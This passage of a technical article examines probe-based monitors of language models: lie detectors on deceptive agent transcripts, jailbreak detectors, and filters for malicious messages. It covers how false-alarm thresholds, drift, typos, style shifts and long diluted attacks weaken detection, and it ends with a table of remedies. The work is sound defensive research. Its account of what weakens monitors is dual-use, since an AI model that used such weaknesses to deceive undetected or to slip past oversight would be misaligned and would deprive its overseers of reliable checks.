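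The false-alarm rates are also for single turns, while the detection rates are for whole transcripts, which averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole transcripts, the actual share must be below 5%, because the probe missed 43% of the deceptive transcripts at that threshold and a higher share of false alarms would make the AUROC lower than 0.979. The false alarms probably cluster in a few transcripts, but a developer would need the rate per transcript to know how many agents the monitor would interrupt.

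AUROC and detection at a low false-alarm rate can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a monitor to rank examples well only where false-alarm rates are low. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, however, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and there were fewer actual false alarms.

A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a probe catches. Tehabsim and colleagues found that their reference-based detector caught 11.4% of suffix jailbreaks on Llama 2 when its false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. An experiment that reported results at only one threshold could make a degradation look useless or perfect, depending on the threshold.

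### A million messages

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 1,000 of them malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. The table applies the detection rates from the typo experiments to this example.

| Messages and probe | Malicious messages caught | Missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, original probe | 974 | 26 | 8.9% |
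| Text with typos, original probe | 854 | 146 | 7.9% |
| Text with typos, after typo augmentation | 938 | 62 | 8.6% |
| Text with typos, readout moved to a fixed suffix | 987 | 13 | 9.0% |

With typo augmentation, the probe catches 84 more malicious messages, which could well justify retraining. Moving the readout catches another 49. But every row has at least ten false alarms for each correct one, so the service would probably need a second, more accurate check on flagged messages before blocking anyone.

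All four rows are for familiar kinds of message. At the 38.9% detection rate that David and colleagues measured on new datasets, the original probe would catch 389 of 1,000 malicious messages, even without typos. If a degradation raised that rate by 10 percentage points, the probe would catch 100 more, a larger gain than typo augmentation gives on familiar messages.

### When the threshold drifts

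The false-alarm rate in the example may also not stay at 1%, because a threshold set on one kind of text often gives a different rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, a linear probe's actual false-alarm rate was between 12.4% and 19.8%, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold on real prompts, the probe's average detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

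*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar problem for a probe that detects whether a model is complying with a request. When the researchers moved the probe from one of 20 subject areas to another, its AUROC was always at least 0.79. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave a median of 7% in the new area, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases. In the million-message example, a rise from 1% to 7% would mean 69,930 false alarms instead of 9,990.

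Drift can make a degradation look better than it is. If training on typos raises every score by the same amount, the probe catches more malicious messages at the old threshold, but it also flags more harmless ones and ranks messages no better than before. A researcher should report the actual false-alarm rate at the old threshold, then compare the probes' detection rates with each threshold reset to give the same false-alarm rate.

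Resetting a threshold takes more harmless examples than one might expect. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than α, Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples as

log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 59 harmless examples, and a 1% limit requires 299. Even then, the threshold has to be as high as the highest score among them, so the probe may catch very little. Ten misspelled versions of one message count as a single example because they aren't independent.

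A new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks requests poorly. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The probes wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones closely. Choosing a new threshold on similar pairs still left an error rate of 23% to 33%.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

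The table covers the four causes of failure described earlier, splits two of them into more specific cases, and adds overfitting and threshold drift. For a lie detector, the three tests by von Klinski and colleagues, which set truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance, are a good way to check the first row.

| Cause of failure | First remedy to try | Result that would count against the remedy |
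|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a confounder | Add examples in which the confounder and the label disagree | AUROC stays low when the confounder is reversed, or rises there but not on new datasets |
| Typos move the activation at the readout position | Read the activation after a fixed suffix | Detection still falls sharply when the message contains typos |
| A new writing style disrupts the features the probe uses | Train on replies that the monitored model writes in several styles | The probe does no better than a matched control on styles left out of training |
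| Harmless tokens dilute the signal | Pool scores within rolling windows | The probe still misses long attacks, or flags many more long harmless prompts |
| The model encodes the new case along a different direction | Add labelled examples of the new case | Detection doesn't improve on other examples of the new case |
| The signal is missing at the chosen layer and token | Train new probes at other layers and tokens | Every new probe fails, even with many labelled examples |
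| The probe overfits a small training set | Tune the L2 penalty | A probe trained with activation noise still transfers better than the tuned one |
| The threshold drifts | Reset it on harmless messages from the service itself | Detection is too low at the new threshold |
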